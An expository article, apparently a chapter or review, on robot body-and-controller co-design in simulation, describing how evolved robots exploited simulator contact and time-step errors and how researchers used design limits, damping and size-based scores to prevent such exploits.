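In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) at Cornell University evolved robots made of soft cubes. Each robot could fill any part of a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Two of the four materials were muscles that swelled and shrank by 20% in a fixed rhythm, one expanding while the other contracted. The other two, one soft and one stiff, did not move by themselves. The robots had no sensors and no controller that could learn, so their movement depended on how the cubes were arranged. The selection score was the distance the centre of mass moved during ten muscle cycles.

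Each run tested 30 robots in each of 1,000 generations, and the team did 35 runs for each version of the experiment, or about a million simulations per version. To save computing time, the simulator chose the time step separately for each robot. Lehman and colleagues (who include Cheney) explain that it used a rule of thumb that robots with more cubes were less stable, so it gave large robots shorter time steps than small ones.

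Evolution then produced robots of only a few cubes. The simulator used a long time step for these robots, so their lowest cubes could sink into the floor before it detected the contact. The contact model pushed the cubes out with a force that added energy, and the cycle repeated when they fell back down. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

Simulators normally use the same time step for every robot. Here the time step depended on the body, so removing cubes from a robot changed how accurately its physics was simulated. In the formula for the foot, doubling the time step quadruples the gain. A small robot may also have benefited from having less weight on each cube that touches the floor.

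The drifting robots are degenerate because they violated the conservation of energy, not because they vibrated. Cheney and colleagues list a gait they call the Jitter among the ordinary ones. In it, a long robot, often made mostly of one kind of muscle, bounces its back end up and down to push itself forward. Muscles can move a body that way, though on video it might look just as suspicious as the drifting. Running a robot again with a shorter time step would help tell the two apart. A robot that moves by its own muscles should cover about the same distance, while one that depends on sinking into the floor should lose most of its speed.

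The team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum number of cubes, and changed how the time step was calculated so that robots sank into the ground less. Lehman and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed. Unlike the other two changes, raising the minimum number of cubes leaves the error in the simulator and bans the bodies that had benefited from it.

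### Limbs that occupy the same space

A program that adds limbs at random will sometimes put one limb inside another. Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2021) faced this problem in *Task-Agnostic Morphology Evolution*, where they evolved walkers and arms from rounded rods in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They warn that without a way to detect such collisions, limbs would grow into each other, making the bodies unrealistic and the simulations unstable.

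The spring from the earlier example shows where the instability can come from. If two limbs start overlapping by 5 cm, a contact spring of 10,000 N/m between them stores 12.5 J before anything has moved. Unlike the energy of Sims's standing towers, this energy would not exist in reality. The instability may also continue after the start if a joint holds the limbs in overlapping positions. The contact force then pushes them apart at every step while the joint pulls them back, and the robot shakes.

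A programmer can avoid this by setting the simulator to ignore contact between limbs. Hejna and colleagues say that earlier work in MuJoCo did so, including Neural Graph Evolution, a 2019 system that evolves bodies and passes controllers from parent to child. Ignoring these contacts removes the false energy and would have stopped Sims's creatures from moving by hitting themselves. It also speeds up the simulation because there are fewer collisions to compute. But a gait may then depend on legs passing through each other, which is impossible in a physical robot.

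An optimizer may even put everything in the same place if nothing prevents it. Lehman and colleagues report a case from chemistry, in which the computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' formula for the forces between atoms was well tested, but it did not cover overlapping atoms. The search placed all the atoms at a single point, where the formula gave a very low energy. After the physicists corrected the formula, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

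Hejna and colleagues kept the contacts between limbs switched on and added a test that rejects an overlapping body before the simulation starts. The test takes little compute because it runs only once per body, while a walking body in their experiment goes through 32 episodes of 350 steps, or 11,200 steps in all. Sims used a similar test in 1994, running a short simulation to push overlapping parts apart and discarding creatures whose parts still overlapped. A test of the starting pose doesn't deal with limbs that collide later, so the contacts must also stay on during the simulation. The test may also reject some good designs whose limbs are packed closely together.

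A soft robot that starts in a sensible shape can still fold until parts of its body overlap. Evolution Gym guards against this in two ways. If a spring in the robot's body stretches or shrinks by more than 25% (3% in rigid blocks), the simulator moves its ends to reduce the strain. Strong muscles can overcome this correction, so the simulator also counts the pairs of surface blocks that collide without being neighbours. If there are more such pairs than surface blocks, the robot loses 3 points and the episode starts again. This penalty is three times the bonus for reaching the end of the course in the walking task. The check still allows some folding, since a solid robot of 5 × 5 blocks has 16 surface blocks and can therefore have up to 16 colliding pairs without a penalty.

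*Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) also uses penalties. It evolves the link lengths and controller of a simulated two-joint arm, with a selection score that combines task error and a penalty for collisions. Such a penalty reduces the benefit of colliding without changing the physics, so it works only if it is larger than whatever the arm can gain by colliding.

### Reinforcement learning has left fewer documented cases

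The exploits of simulator errors described so far all come from evolutionary search. Ha's tower came from reinforcement learning, but it fell under correct physics. In reinforcement learning studies of co-design, contact errors appear mainly as a hazard that the programmers have guarded against. Bhatia and colleagues train controllers with reinforcement learning, and their check for folding suggests that folding was a problem, but they don't describe a robot that scored higher by folding. Hejna and colleagues don't use reinforcement learning to choose their bodies, and they don't report a body that scored higher because its limbs overlapped. Their score favours bodies whose final position reveals which movements they made, so a robot that flew apart unpredictably should do badly.

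Li, Matthews and Kriegman (2023) offer the closest comparison with Cheney's soft robots in *Reinforcement learning for freeform robot design*. They use reinforcement learning to train a program that places small bundles of soft cubes in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. Like Cheney, they reward the distance a robot moves. They use a settling phase like Sims's to rule out falling towers, but they mention no robot that exploited the floor. Their time step was 0.000118 s.

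Reinforcement learning maximizes the same kind of score in the same kind of simulator, so a body that gains false energy would score just as well. The absence of a well-documented example, including from 2025 and 2026, is therefore not good evidence that reinforcement learning is any safer. The safeguards may work, or programmers may fix such errors during development and never write about them.

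### What the repairs cost

Shortening the time step reduces the error itself. Evolution Gym's controllers give 50 commands per second, while its physics runs at 1,500 steps per second, or 30 steps per command. With one physics step per command, the late first push in the foot example could add 400% to the energy. With 30, it adds at most 0.4%. The program has to do 30 times as many physics calculations, but this is practical in Evolution Gym because its physics is simple. Bhatia and colleagues report hundreds of simulation steps per second on one processor core, and they can train a robot in minutes on a four-core machine.

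Short time steps require much more computation in three dimensions and with thousands of cubes. Li and colleagues needed 42,000 steps for a five-second settling phase and another 42,000 for the five-second test that followed. With steps of 0.01 s, the full ten seconds would take 1,000 steps. Each of their five training runs took about 28 hours on two or three high-end graphics processors, and the robots were still improving at the end. Li and colleagues suggest simulating the robot's surface, where contact takes place, more finely than its interior.

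Damping removes energy during contact, which offsets the energy the error adds. It takes little computation, but it removes real energy as well as false energy. To cancel the worst case in the foot example, the floor would have to absorb half of the energy after every landing. A foot that landed at the right moment and gained no false energy would then leave at 2.1 m/s instead of 3 m/s. Some damping is realistic, because real feet and floors also absorb energy, but heavy damping puts hopping and running robots at a disadvantage and can change which body wins.

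Another approach is to limit how quickly the robot can move its muscles, since many exploits depend on rapid shaking. In Evolution Gym, a muscle does not jump to the length that the controller asks for. The simulator sets its new resting length to a weighted average

$$\alpha \times \text{requested length} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{current length}$$

with $\alpha$ well below 0.5, so short, abrupt commands have little effect. Mertan and Cheney (2024), in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, use the same simulator and also repeat every command for five steps, to limit fast movements that might make the simulation unstable. At 50 steps per second, this leaves the controller with ten decisions per second.

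A robot that must catch a falling object might need to react faster than that, but slower commands seem to do little harm to walking. Mertan and Cheney compared learned controllers that sense the robot's own state with a fixed rhythm in which the muscles alternate between full expansion and full contraction. The fixed rhythm did better on both flat ground and a soft bridge, with ten runs for each comparison, so quick reactions can't have been essential. However, slower commands don't stop a body from bouncing on the floor by itself, as the few-cube robots could once the contact force had started to throw them upwards.

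When a simulation breaks down completely, the program can throw the result away. Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 with a commercial physics engine and a long time step of 0.05 s. Some of their creatures moved so violently that the engine could no longer compute the forces, and their parts flew off in random directions. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* explains that they counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the trial when there were too many, or when parts moved impossibly fast. A run took four to eight hours on one PC, and could have taken several days with a time step ten times shorter.

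Such a filter catches explosions, but it may miss a creature that gains a little energy at every step. It can also discard a vigorous creature that would have worked in a more accurate simulation. Taylor and Massey later tried other engines and found weaknesses in all of them. They concluded that evolutionary experiments would probably need stability checks with any engine.

This is also a reason to test the winning bodies in a second simulator. Two engines that compute contact differently are unlikely to make the same error, so a body that relies on an error in one should lose its advantage in the other. A good robot can also fail in the second simulator, because its controller learned to handle the friction and softness of the first. Retraining the controller there before comparing scores would reduce this problem but would require another training run. Repeating the test in the original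 simulator with half the time step is simpler and only doubles the computation for the few winning bodies. Neither test helps during the search, which may already have run for days on bodies that turn out to be worthless.

Building the robot is another test, although a robot can fail it for reasons unrelated to contact errors. *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019) describes an earlier silicone robot that changed shape as the simulation predicted but could not hold up its own weight.

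## 2018 to 2025: limits on which bodies may be built

The simulator allowed the silicone robot that could not hold up its own weight. A programmer can keep such bodies out of the search by narrowing the design space. This takes almost no computation and leaves the reward and the physics unchanged. But every limit also removes untested bodies, some of which might have been good.

Researchers have used at least six kinds of limit on robot bodies. These differ in whether they prevent a robot from scoring by falling over and whether they rule out limbs too thin to build.

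| Limit | Stops falling towers? | Stops impossibly thin limbs? | Good designs it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range for each measurement | Yes, if the maximum length is low enough | Only below the minimum thickness | Proportions far from the original |
| Blocks on a grid | Yes, if the grid is low | Mostly, since no limb is thinner than a block | Tapered limbs, in-between lengths |
| Ready-made parts with assembly rules | Only if the rules limit how many parts can form a chain | Yes, if the parts are sturdy | The same robot with parts of other sizes |
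| Caps on the number and size of limbs | Yes, if both caps are low | No | Long bodies with many joints |
| Left-right symmetry | No | No | Robots whose two legs do different jobs |
| Realistic weights for limbs and motors | No | No, they favour thin limbs | Few, if the weights are accurate |

### A range for each measurement

Ha's limit of 75% on either side of the original leg is a range of this kind. Schaff, Yunis and colleagues (2018) also used ranges in *Jointly Learning to Construct and Control Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they optimized the length and radius of the body parts of three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant. They don't give the ranges, but they describe them as "a proxy for fabrication constraints". The ranges still included many robots that were clearly useless for walking, because Schaff and colleagues wanted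 the program to find and reject those itself.

Their program keeps a probability distribution over bodies, made up of eight bell curves that initially span the ranges. It draws bodies from this distribution and trains one controller for all of them, which receives each body's measurements along with its sensor readings. After a warm-up period, the program also shifts the curves towards the bodies that earn more reward, and from time to time it drops the worse half of the curves. At the end it fixes a single body and trains the controller on it a little longer.

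On level ground, seven of the eight runs with the walker produced long, thin legs with small feet, and the robot ran with long strides. The eighth run produced even longer legs and long feet, and the robot walked on its knees. Walking on the knees is odd, but neither design is degenerate, because both robots kept going under their own power. The task rewarded forward progress and staying upright, ended each episode when the robot fell, and did not require the robot to walk on its feet.

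Separate ranges for each measurement cannot express a relation between two measurements. A workshop may be able to make a rod 1 m long and a rod 5 mm thick, but if the ranges allow both values, they also allow a 1 m leg that is 5 mm thick, which would probably bend under the robot.

Ranges also do little when a search settles on the wrong behaviour. When Schaff and colleagues put the ant on a five-degree slope, seven of eight runs ended with a robot that balanced without moving forward. They believe the early controller could not get many of the sampled bodies to move uphill, so it learned to stand still, which was safer. The program then shifted towards large bodies that could balance with little energy but were even harder to move. These bodies defeated the purpose of the task but earned very little reward, so the search had failed rather than found an exploit. Halving the reward for staying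 upright during training got the robots moving in all eight runs.

### Blocks and assembly rules

Evolution Gym's robots have to fit on a grid of square blocks. On a 5 × 5 grid, no body can be more than five blocks tall, so even the tallest column moves its centre by only about three block widths when it topples. A straight limb can be at most five times as long as it is thick.

The grid excludes a leg that is two and a half blocks long, or one that tapers towards the foot. Smaller blocks would allow both, but halving their size also allows limbs that are twice as slender. Blocks also do not protect against errors in the simulator. The robots that shook themselves across the floor in Cheney and colleagues' experiment were valid arrangements of a few cubes.

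RoboGrammar, which Allan Zhao and colleagues published in 2020, builds robots from parts using rules for joining them. Computer scientists call such a set of rules a grammar because it works like the rules for forming sentences. A toy grammar for robots might have three rules: a body segment may become two segments in a row, a segment may gain a pair of legs, and a leg may gain another joint and link. The program starts with one segment and applies the rules repeatedly. Every robot it can build has connected parts, because no rule produces a loose leg. But these rules still allow a tower, since the program can apply the last rule fifty times, so the designer also has to limit the number of parts.

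Wang and colleagues write in their survey of co-design that grammars restrict the search to plausible designs and make the results easier to manufacture. They add that the rules reflect the biases of the experts who wrote them and can exclude new or finely adjusted bodies.

A study at Purdue University gives some idea of how much fine adjustment of a robot's body can raise its reward. In *Co-design of Embodied Neural Intelligence via Constrained Evolution*, Wang, Benes and colleagues (2022) note that RoboGrammar's parts have fixed lengths and densities. They let a program adjust these and other properties of an existing robot by nominally up to 20%, which raised its reward from 572 to 921. According to the journal version, *Evolution-Based Shape and Behavior Co-Design of Virtual Agents* (Wang, Benes and colleagues, 2024), the robot's original design came from RoboGrammar.

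The 61% gain probably overstates how much fixed parts limit performance, because the Purdue team measured it with their own reward, which RoboGrammar had not optimized the robot for. The 20% limit also allowed some parts to change by more than 20%. The preprint's appendix lists one part of this robot that grew from 0.30 to 0.56 in length, and another whose density fell from 5.00 to 2.59.

A program can also combine the two approaches, using a grammar for the structure and continuous adjustment for the sizes. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 system that designed drones this way and found both the standard layouts and new ones.

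### Limb counts, trees and symmetry

If a program can add limbs as well as resize them, a maximum length per limb does not limit the body's overall size, because ten 1 m limbs joined end to end make a 10 m tower. Hejna and colleagues therefore capped both the number of limbs and their size.

A cap on the number of parts can exclude good designs. In one test in the journal version of the Purdue study, the program could also split a robot's fastest-growing part in two or delete its fastest-shrinking one. It split the torso of a long, many-legged robot, giving the robot another joint to swing its body with. The reward rose to 2,211, compared with 1,737 for the best version with the original number of parts. Three more rounds of splitting and one deletion brought no further gain.

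In 2021, Agrim Gupta and colleagues introduced a larger design space called UNIMAL. Its robots are trees, in which every part except the root is attached to exactly one parent part. The program can therefore add or remove a branch without disturbing the rest of the body. The tree rule excludes mechanisms with closed loops, such as a leg made of two parallel bars that rejoin at the ankle. It still allows towers, because a pole made of links in a row is also a tree.

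UNIMAL robots must also be symmetric. Symmetry does not prevent towers either, since a robot with two equally long legs can fall over just as one with unequal legs can. Its main benefit is a smaller search. Howard, Lowe and Geles (2020), in *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots*, estimate that a six-legged robot with three links per leg would need 222 numbers to describe it if every part could differ. Mirroring the left and right sides, and letting the legs vary only gradually from front to back, cuts this to 50.

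How many good designs a symmetry rule excludes depends on the robot. Schaff and colleagues let all four legs of their ant differ, but on level ground the program still made them roughly the same size and shape, so a symmetry rule would have excluded little. They did require the walker's two legs to match. That rule would have excluded Ha's best walker for the obstacle course, which had one leg with a thick lower part and another that was thin throughout.

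Rules about structure do not necessarily make robots look natural. The Purdue team showed 21 people nine short videos, three each from Gupta's study, RoboGrammar and their own work, and asked how realistic the motion was compared with living creatures. Viewers rated the videos from Gupta's study significantly less realistic than the other two sets, which did not differ significantly from each other. Three videos per system is a small sample, and because the question was about motion, the ratings do not show which robots could be built.

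### Why a long limb is costly and a thin one is cheap

Fixed density gives length a price. Suppose that a limb is a solid rod of length $L$, radius $r$ and density $\rho$, with a motor at one end. Its mass and its moment of inertia, which is its resistance to being swung, are

$$m = \rho\pi r^2 L \qquad\qquad I = \frac{mL^2}{3} = \frac{\rho\pi r^2 L^3}{3}$$

Ignoring gravity, a motor with maximum torque $\tau$ can give a limb an angular acceleration of at most $\tau/I$, where $I$ is the limb's moment of inertia about the joint. Doubling the limb's length at the same thickness multiplies its inertia by eight, so the same motor takes almost three times as long to swing it through a given angle. A robot with longer legs therefore takes far fewer steps in the same time, although each step is longer.

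The optimizer can avoid this price by making the limb thinner. In reality, thin limbs break. If a force $F$ pushes sideways on the free end, the greatest stress in the rod is

$$\sigma = \frac{4FL}{\pi r^3}$$

The next table gives the effect of three changes, as multiples of the original values.

| Change to the limb | Mass | Torque needed to hold it level | Inertia | Stress under the same force |
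|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Half as thick | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Twice as long, 35% as thick | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 45 |

The limb in the last row is twice as long as the original but weighs a quarter as much and is just as easy to swing. Its only disadvantage is higher stress, which does not matter in a simulator whose parts never break. Many co-design programs therefore find long, thin legs, and realistic weights alone push them further that way. The part of Ha's ant with 170% of its original length and 26% of its original radius would have to withstand about 97 times the original stress.

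A programmer could add strength without simulating how the limb bends. If the material fails at a stress $\sigma_{\max}$, the formula gives a minimum radius for each length:

$$r \geq \left(\frac{4FL}{\pi\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{1/3}$$

If a limb at this minimum doubles in length, it must become 26% thicker, and its inertia rises by a factor of 12.7. The optimizer could still choose long legs, but it could no longer make them light by making them arbitrarily thin. The formula leaves out impacts, buckling and the limb's own weight, so a real design would need a safety margin.

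Limits on a robot's weight or motor strength do not prevent falling-tower designs. A heavy pole and a light one of the same height take the same time to fall and land in the same place, and neither needs a motor.

### Motors that weigh something

The motors need limits as well. If the optimizer can make a motor stronger without making it heavier, it will probably raise the strength to near the maximum. In one of the Purdue team's runs with a limit of 20%, the maximum torque rose from 5.00 to 5.97, just short of the highest value allowed. In the same run, the density of two parts fell by 30%, as if a lighter material could be used without any drawback.

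Howard and colleagues, who work in Brisbane, tied strength to weight. They were looking for improvements to MAX, a walking robot more than 2 m tall that weighs only about 60 kg and can step over undergrowth in a rainforest. They gave the body a fixed density and made the legs hollow tubes with the density of carbon fibre. From the data sheets of five commercial motors, they derived a formula for the mass of a motor in kilograms:

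$$m_{\text{motor}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\max}\,\omega_{\max}}{13{,}000}}$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the maximum torque in newton-metres and $\omega_{\max}$ the maximum speed in radians per second. Each joint also has 0.2 kg of housing and linkages. Howard and colleagues write that this trade-off prevents evolution from simply choosing the highest torque.

The effect appears to be weaker. At the highest speed allowed, 1.5 radians per second, a motor with the minimum torque of 50 N·m weighs 76 g and one with the maximum of 200 N·m weighs 152 g. Upgrading all 18 motors of a six-legged robot from the weakest to the strongest adds 1.4 kg, or about 2% of the robot's weight. The simulation puts each motor at the tip of its link, where extra weight makes the leg harder to swing, so the added weight matters somewhat more than the 2% figure implies. But a real joint with four times the torque would probably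 also need a heavier gearbox, whereas the 0.2 kg in the simulation stays the same. Howard and colleagues don't report which torques the best robots had.

They also required the whole robot to weigh at most 60 kg, stand at least 2 m tall, move faster than 1 m/s and be able to carry 10 kg. The program replaced any robot that failed a requirement with a new random robot. It is unclear how strictly the program applied the weight limit, because the best tenth of the robots averaged between 62 and 66 kg, depending on how the program chose their controllers.

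One surviving design was a low robot with splayed legs that moved like a pond skater, an insect that slides across water. It used little energy but put high structural stress on its legs. Howard and colleagues remark that it may be useful only for skating over ice. MAX has to be tall to step over plants, so this design defeats its purpose. They don't explain how such a low robot met the height limit.

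The selection score helps explain why splayed legs did well. It rewarded low energy use per unit of weight and distance, and the program computed energy from torque multiplied by joint speed. A joint that holds a heavy load without moving has zero speed, so it uses no energy in this calculation, although an electric motor would use power to hold the same load. If six feet share the weight of a 60 kg robot equally, a foot placed 2 m out to the side requires 196 N·m at the hip, just within the limit of 200 N·m. The simulated robot could hold that pose indefinitely without using energy, and its rigid legs could not break.

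The program sorted robots by six features, such as leg length and number of legs, and kept the best one for each combination. The pond skater was therefore only a minor problem, because an engineer could look through the collection and discard it. A search that returned only the robot with the highest score might have returned only the pond skater.

### Whether a tighter limit gives a better robot

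The Purdue preprint reports a case in which the robot with the tighter limit did better, although limits normally reduce performance somewhat because the optimizer has fewer bodies to choose from. The system's user supplies a robot and specifies which parts may change and by how much. Reinforcement learning trains a controller for the original robot, whose reward serves as the baseline. A genetic algorithm then breeds generations of 150 variants, each from the best 20% of the previous generation. All the variants share one controller.

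Wang, Benes and colleagues ran this twice on the same robot, once with the whole body free to change and once with only the legs free:

| Generation | Whole body may change | Only the legs may change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132% | 121% |
| 5 | 166% | 192% |
| 15 | 184% | 226% |
| 25 | 199% | 245% |
| 35 | 228% | 253% |

The percentages are relative to the baseline, but the preprint gives two values for it, 473 in the text and 960 in the results table. The final rewards of 2,169 and 2,428 match the percentages only if the baseline is 960. The table also marks the torso as free to change in both runs, which contradicts the text.

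The journal version did not resolve this. Its text repeats the 473, the 228% and the 253%, but the caption of its main figure gives improvements of 27, 48, 61 and 92% for the robot with a fixed number of parts. Elsewhere, the article lists a reward of 2,190 for a late design of the same robot, which is 228% of 960 and so gives the 228% some support. It lists no similar result to support the 253%, and its main figure no longer includes the run in which only the legs changed.

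Even if both percentages are right, they don't show that the better robot has an unchanged torso. Every body in the smaller design space is also in the larger one, provided that the legs have the same ranges in both. In symbols, if $\Omega_{\text{legs}}$ is part of $\Omega_{\text{all}}$, then

$$\max_{\omega \in \Omega_{\text{legs}}} R(\omega) \;\leq\; \max_{\omega \in \Omega_{\text{all}}} R(\omega)$$

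where $R(\omega)$ is the reward of body $\omega$ with its best controller. The search with the whole body free could have found the robot that reached 253%, and did not. So the limit made the search easier, presumably because 150 variants cover a few leg measurements more thoroughly than a whole body, and because the shared controller had to cope with less variety.

The last ten generations are further evidence for this. The run with the whole body free gained 29 percentage points and the other run only 8, so the first might have caught up with more time. A simple test would be to take the winner with the evolved legs, let its torso evolve too, and continue the run.

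Which part the user freezes also matters. With another robot, evolving only the legs raised the reward to 162% of the baseline, while evolving only the torso raised it to 127%. Freezing the legs to preserve the robot's appearance would have lost most of the available gain.

Very wide limits worked poorly in this system. In the journal version, Wang, Benes and colleagues report that a range of 90% in either direction quickly led to what they call degenerated configurations, and that robots did not move at all with 100% or more. Unlike Ha's tower, these bodies scored poorly, so they are not exploits. The researchers blame inefficient sampling for the failure at 90%. At 100% the cause may be simpler, since a range that wide allows parts of zero length and motors of zero strength.

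Ha's range of 75% was nearly as wide and gave good results, but Ha's program ran for thousands of generations and drew a separate set of controller weights for each body. The Purdue program ran for about 30 generations of half a minute each. The widest useful range therefore depends on how thoroughly the program can search it.

### Limits taken from manufacturing

In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues write that many co-design methods "still operate in largely unconstrained settings". They warn that this can produce bodies that are needlessly complex for a single task, or trivial ones that are useless for any other. Their claim about "many" methods is a judgement rather than the result of a count. These methods often lack limits set by materials, motors or what a workshop can make, but they may still have others. Even the survey's own BipedalWalker example has a size limit.

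Limits that a programmer could add to the body include structural stability, the available materials, the range of each joint and the strength of its motor. Some methods instead include manufacturing time and cost in the score, which discourages an expensive body without forbidding it.

Engineers can already compute whether a part is strong enough. Wang and colleagues describe a neighbouring field, computational robot design, in which programs handle structural feasibility, choice of materials and fabrication but often simplify the controller. In co-design, a person commonly checks whether the robot can be made only after the search has selected it. That check, like a test in a second simulator, comes too late to guide the search.

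Some recent methods use a large language model to propose bodies. One of them, RoboMorph (2025), describes each robot with a grammar, so assembly rules still apply to the model's proposals. Wang and colleagues caution that such models do not guarantee a feasible or physically consistent design. They suggest that future systems could divide the work among several programs, one of which would ensure that the robot can be built.

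## 2018 to 2026: scores that reward small bodies

A size limit rules out some bodies but doesn't affect how the rest are scored. A designer can instead lower the score for every bit of extra material. This stops a body from winning just because it is big, and the designer doesn't have to guess the right maximum in advance. But the search can then raise the score by shrinking the body, and some formulas reward small size so heavily that a tiny robot beats one that travels much further.

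### Why designers charge for size

Some scores reward small bodies to save material. In *Learning to Design and Use Tools for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), a program designs a tool and learns to catch balls with it. A small tool takes less material than a large one but has to move further to catch the balls, which uses more energy. A parameter in the score sets how much each saving counts. Of four agents trained with different values of this parameter, those rewarded more for saving material used smaller tools and moved more.

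The other reason is that many scores increase with size. Mishra and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Task-Aware Morphology Optimization of Planar Manipulators via Reinforcement Learning*, let a program choose the link lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ of a two-part robot arm. They scored the arm on manipulability, a standard measure of how easily its hand can move in different directions:

$$w = L_1 L_2\,|\sin\theta_2|$$

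where $\theta_2$ is the angle of the elbow. Suppose that the hand has to trace a circle of radius $R$ around the base, and that both links have length $L$. The geometry of the triangle then gives

$$w = R\sqrt{L^2 - R^2/4}$$

which has no maximum. Links of length $0.71R$ put the elbow at a right angle and score $0.5R^2$. Links of length $2R$ score $1.94R^2$, although the arm has to fold back on itself to reach the circle.

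Mishra and Chakrabarty call such designs "trivial solutions" and subtract a penalty of $W(L_1 + L_2)$, where $W$ is a weight. Lengthening both links by one unit raises the penalty by $2W$ and, in a long arm, raises the manipulability by about $R$. The penalty therefore stops the growth only if $W$ is greater than $R/2$. With a smaller weight, the longest arm allowed still scores highest. Some of their scores avoid the problem by using $|\sin\theta_2|$ alone, which is highest when the elbow is at a right angle and does not depend on the link lengths.

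### Ha's bonus for small legs

Ha added a size term to his 2018 walking experiment because he wanted a design that used as little material as possible and still performed satisfactorily. He multiplied the reward by

$$1 + \log\frac{A_0}{A}$$

where $A_0$ is the area of the original legs, seen from the side, and $A$ is the area of the new ones. The training method and the limit of 75% stayed the same.

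The next table gives the results of the main runs. Ha reports the leg areas and the plain scores, and the last two columns follow from his formula if the logarithm is natural.

| Course | Body | Leg area | Plain score | Factor | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | Original | 100% | 347 | 1.00 | 347 |
| Nearly flat | Learned without the bonus | 33% | 359 | 2.11 | 757 |
| Nearly flat | Learned with the bonus | 8% | 323 | 3.53 | 1,139 |
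| Obstacles | Original | 100% | 313 | 1.00 | 313 |
| Obstacles | Learned without the bonus | 95% | 335 | 1.05 | 352 |
| Obstacles | Learned with the bonus | 27% | 312 | 2.31 | 721 |

On flat ground, the walker with the smallest legs is the worst of the three at walking, but it wins by a wide margin under the score that rewards small bodies. Base-10 logarithms would shrink the margin but not change the order. This walker's plain score also varied much more between trials, with a standard deviation of 68 compared with 0.9 for the original body, which suggests that it sometimes fell.

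Ha asked for small legs and the robot still walks, so this body is not degenerate. Its main run was also the worst of ten. The ten runs averaged 330 points, compared with 345 for the original body, and all passed the 300-point threshold. If the other runs produced similar legs, Ha gave up about 4% of the score to save roughly nine tenths of the material.

All four leg widths shrank to the minimum, so the limit determined how thin the legs became. The lengths stopped at 30 to 34% of the original, slightly above the minimum. Legs of the minimum length would have raised the factor to 3.77, and a walker with them would have won with any plain score above 302. Presumably the search found no way to walk that well on legs that short.

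On the obstacle course, by contrast, one leg grew from 68 units to 82, and the other shrank only to 63. The search reduced the legs' area by making them a quarter as wide. The bonus depends on area, so thinning a leg raises it as much as shortening the leg does, and short legs are a serious handicap on this course. The tallest stumps are 28 units high, while the small flat-ground walker's legs are only 22 units long. Ha writes that the agent could not solve the obstacle course with a body that small.

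However, the formula alone would not have ruled out the small body. A robot with legs at 8% of the original area needs a plain score of only 204, far short of solving the task, to beat the winner on the obstacle course. The small body lost because the stumps and pits were too hard for it. It would have won on a course where a tiny robot could get two thirds of the way.

Multiplying the reward by the factor is better than adding a bonus in one respect, because a robot that goes nowhere earns nothing, however small it is. But multiplying causes problems when the reward is negative. A fall loses 100 points with the original legs and 353 with the 8% legs, so the factor favours larger legs while the controllers are still falling over. Once the legs have more than 2.72 times their original area, the logarithm drops below −1 and the factor becomes negative. Ha allowed legs of up to 3.06 times the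 original area. At that size the factor is −0.12, and as the formula is written, a fall would earn 12 points. Ha reports no walker that settled on legs this large.

A bonus for small leg area stops falling towers, like the one Ha found when he removed the limit, only if something else sets a minimum thickness. If the legs were 38 times as long as the original ones and just as wide, the bonus would multiply the tower's 357 points by −2.6. But without a limit, the search can change the widths too. Legs that are 38 times as long and 1/38 as wide have the original area, so the tower would keep its 357 points and beat the original walker. Even thinner legs would score higher.

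### Distance divided by volume

Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMoRe*, made size count for much more. In their system, a large language model proposes 25 bodies for a task and writes five reward functions as program code. Reinforcement learning trains a controller for each of the 125 combinations. The language model then revises the best few, changing the body and the reward in turn. The selection score, which they call efficiency, is

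$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{distance travelled}}{\text{volume of the robot}}$$

with the height of the jump in place of the distance in a jumping task. The rewards that they publish pay for things like speed, stability and low effort, and none of them mentions size. Volume therefore affects which body the system keeps but not how its controller learns to move.

They chose this measure to encourage the language model to use less material instead of relying on "brute-force scaling". One of their comparisons supports this concern. A bulky Ant with short legs rolled 109 units, while a slender one with long legs covered 60 by jumping. The roller scored higher on distance, much like the large ball that Ha warned about, but it had nine times the volume, so its efficiency was 289 and the jumper's was 1,458.

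In the main experiment, RoboMoRe's Ant had an efficiency (distance divided by body volume) of 31,038, compared with 68 for the standard Ant designed by people. It travelled 13 times as far as the standard Ant with about a thirty-fourth of the volume, calculated from the distances and efficiencies that Fang and colleagues report. The Ant that travelled furthest came from Bayesian optimization, a general method for choosing which candidate to test next. It covered 390 units, while an Ant from a method in which the language model changed only the body covered 143. But the Ant from Bayesian optimization had 20 times the volume, so its efficiency was 707, compared with 5,204 for the other Ant.

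The table compares RoboMoRe with the human designs on all eight tasks. Ant-Powered has motors twice as strong, and Ant-Desert replaces the floor with desert terrain.

| Task | Distance or height, human design | Distance or height, RoboMoRe | RoboMoRe's volume, relative to human design | RoboMoRe's efficiency, relative to human design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12.4 | 165 | 2.9% | 455 times |
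| Ant-Powered | 4.8 | 70 | 1.2% | 1,250 times |
| Ant-Desert | 5.4 | 40 | 0.6% | 1,240 times |
| Ant-Jump | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9% | 132 times |
| Hopper | 6.9 | 15 | 25% | 9 times |
| Half-Cheetah | 254 | 136 | 1.3% | 41 times |
| Swimmer | 2.0 | 109 | 1.8% | 3,056 times |
| Walker | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.2% | 39 times |

Two of RoboMoRe's winning designs travelled less far than the human designs they replaced. The Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner seen from the side, covered about half the distance, and the Walker covered 87%. In five of the eight tasks, another robot in the comparison went further or jumped higher than RoboMoRe's. One Ant jumped 3.6 times as high as RoboMoRe's but scored lower because it had 14 times the volume.

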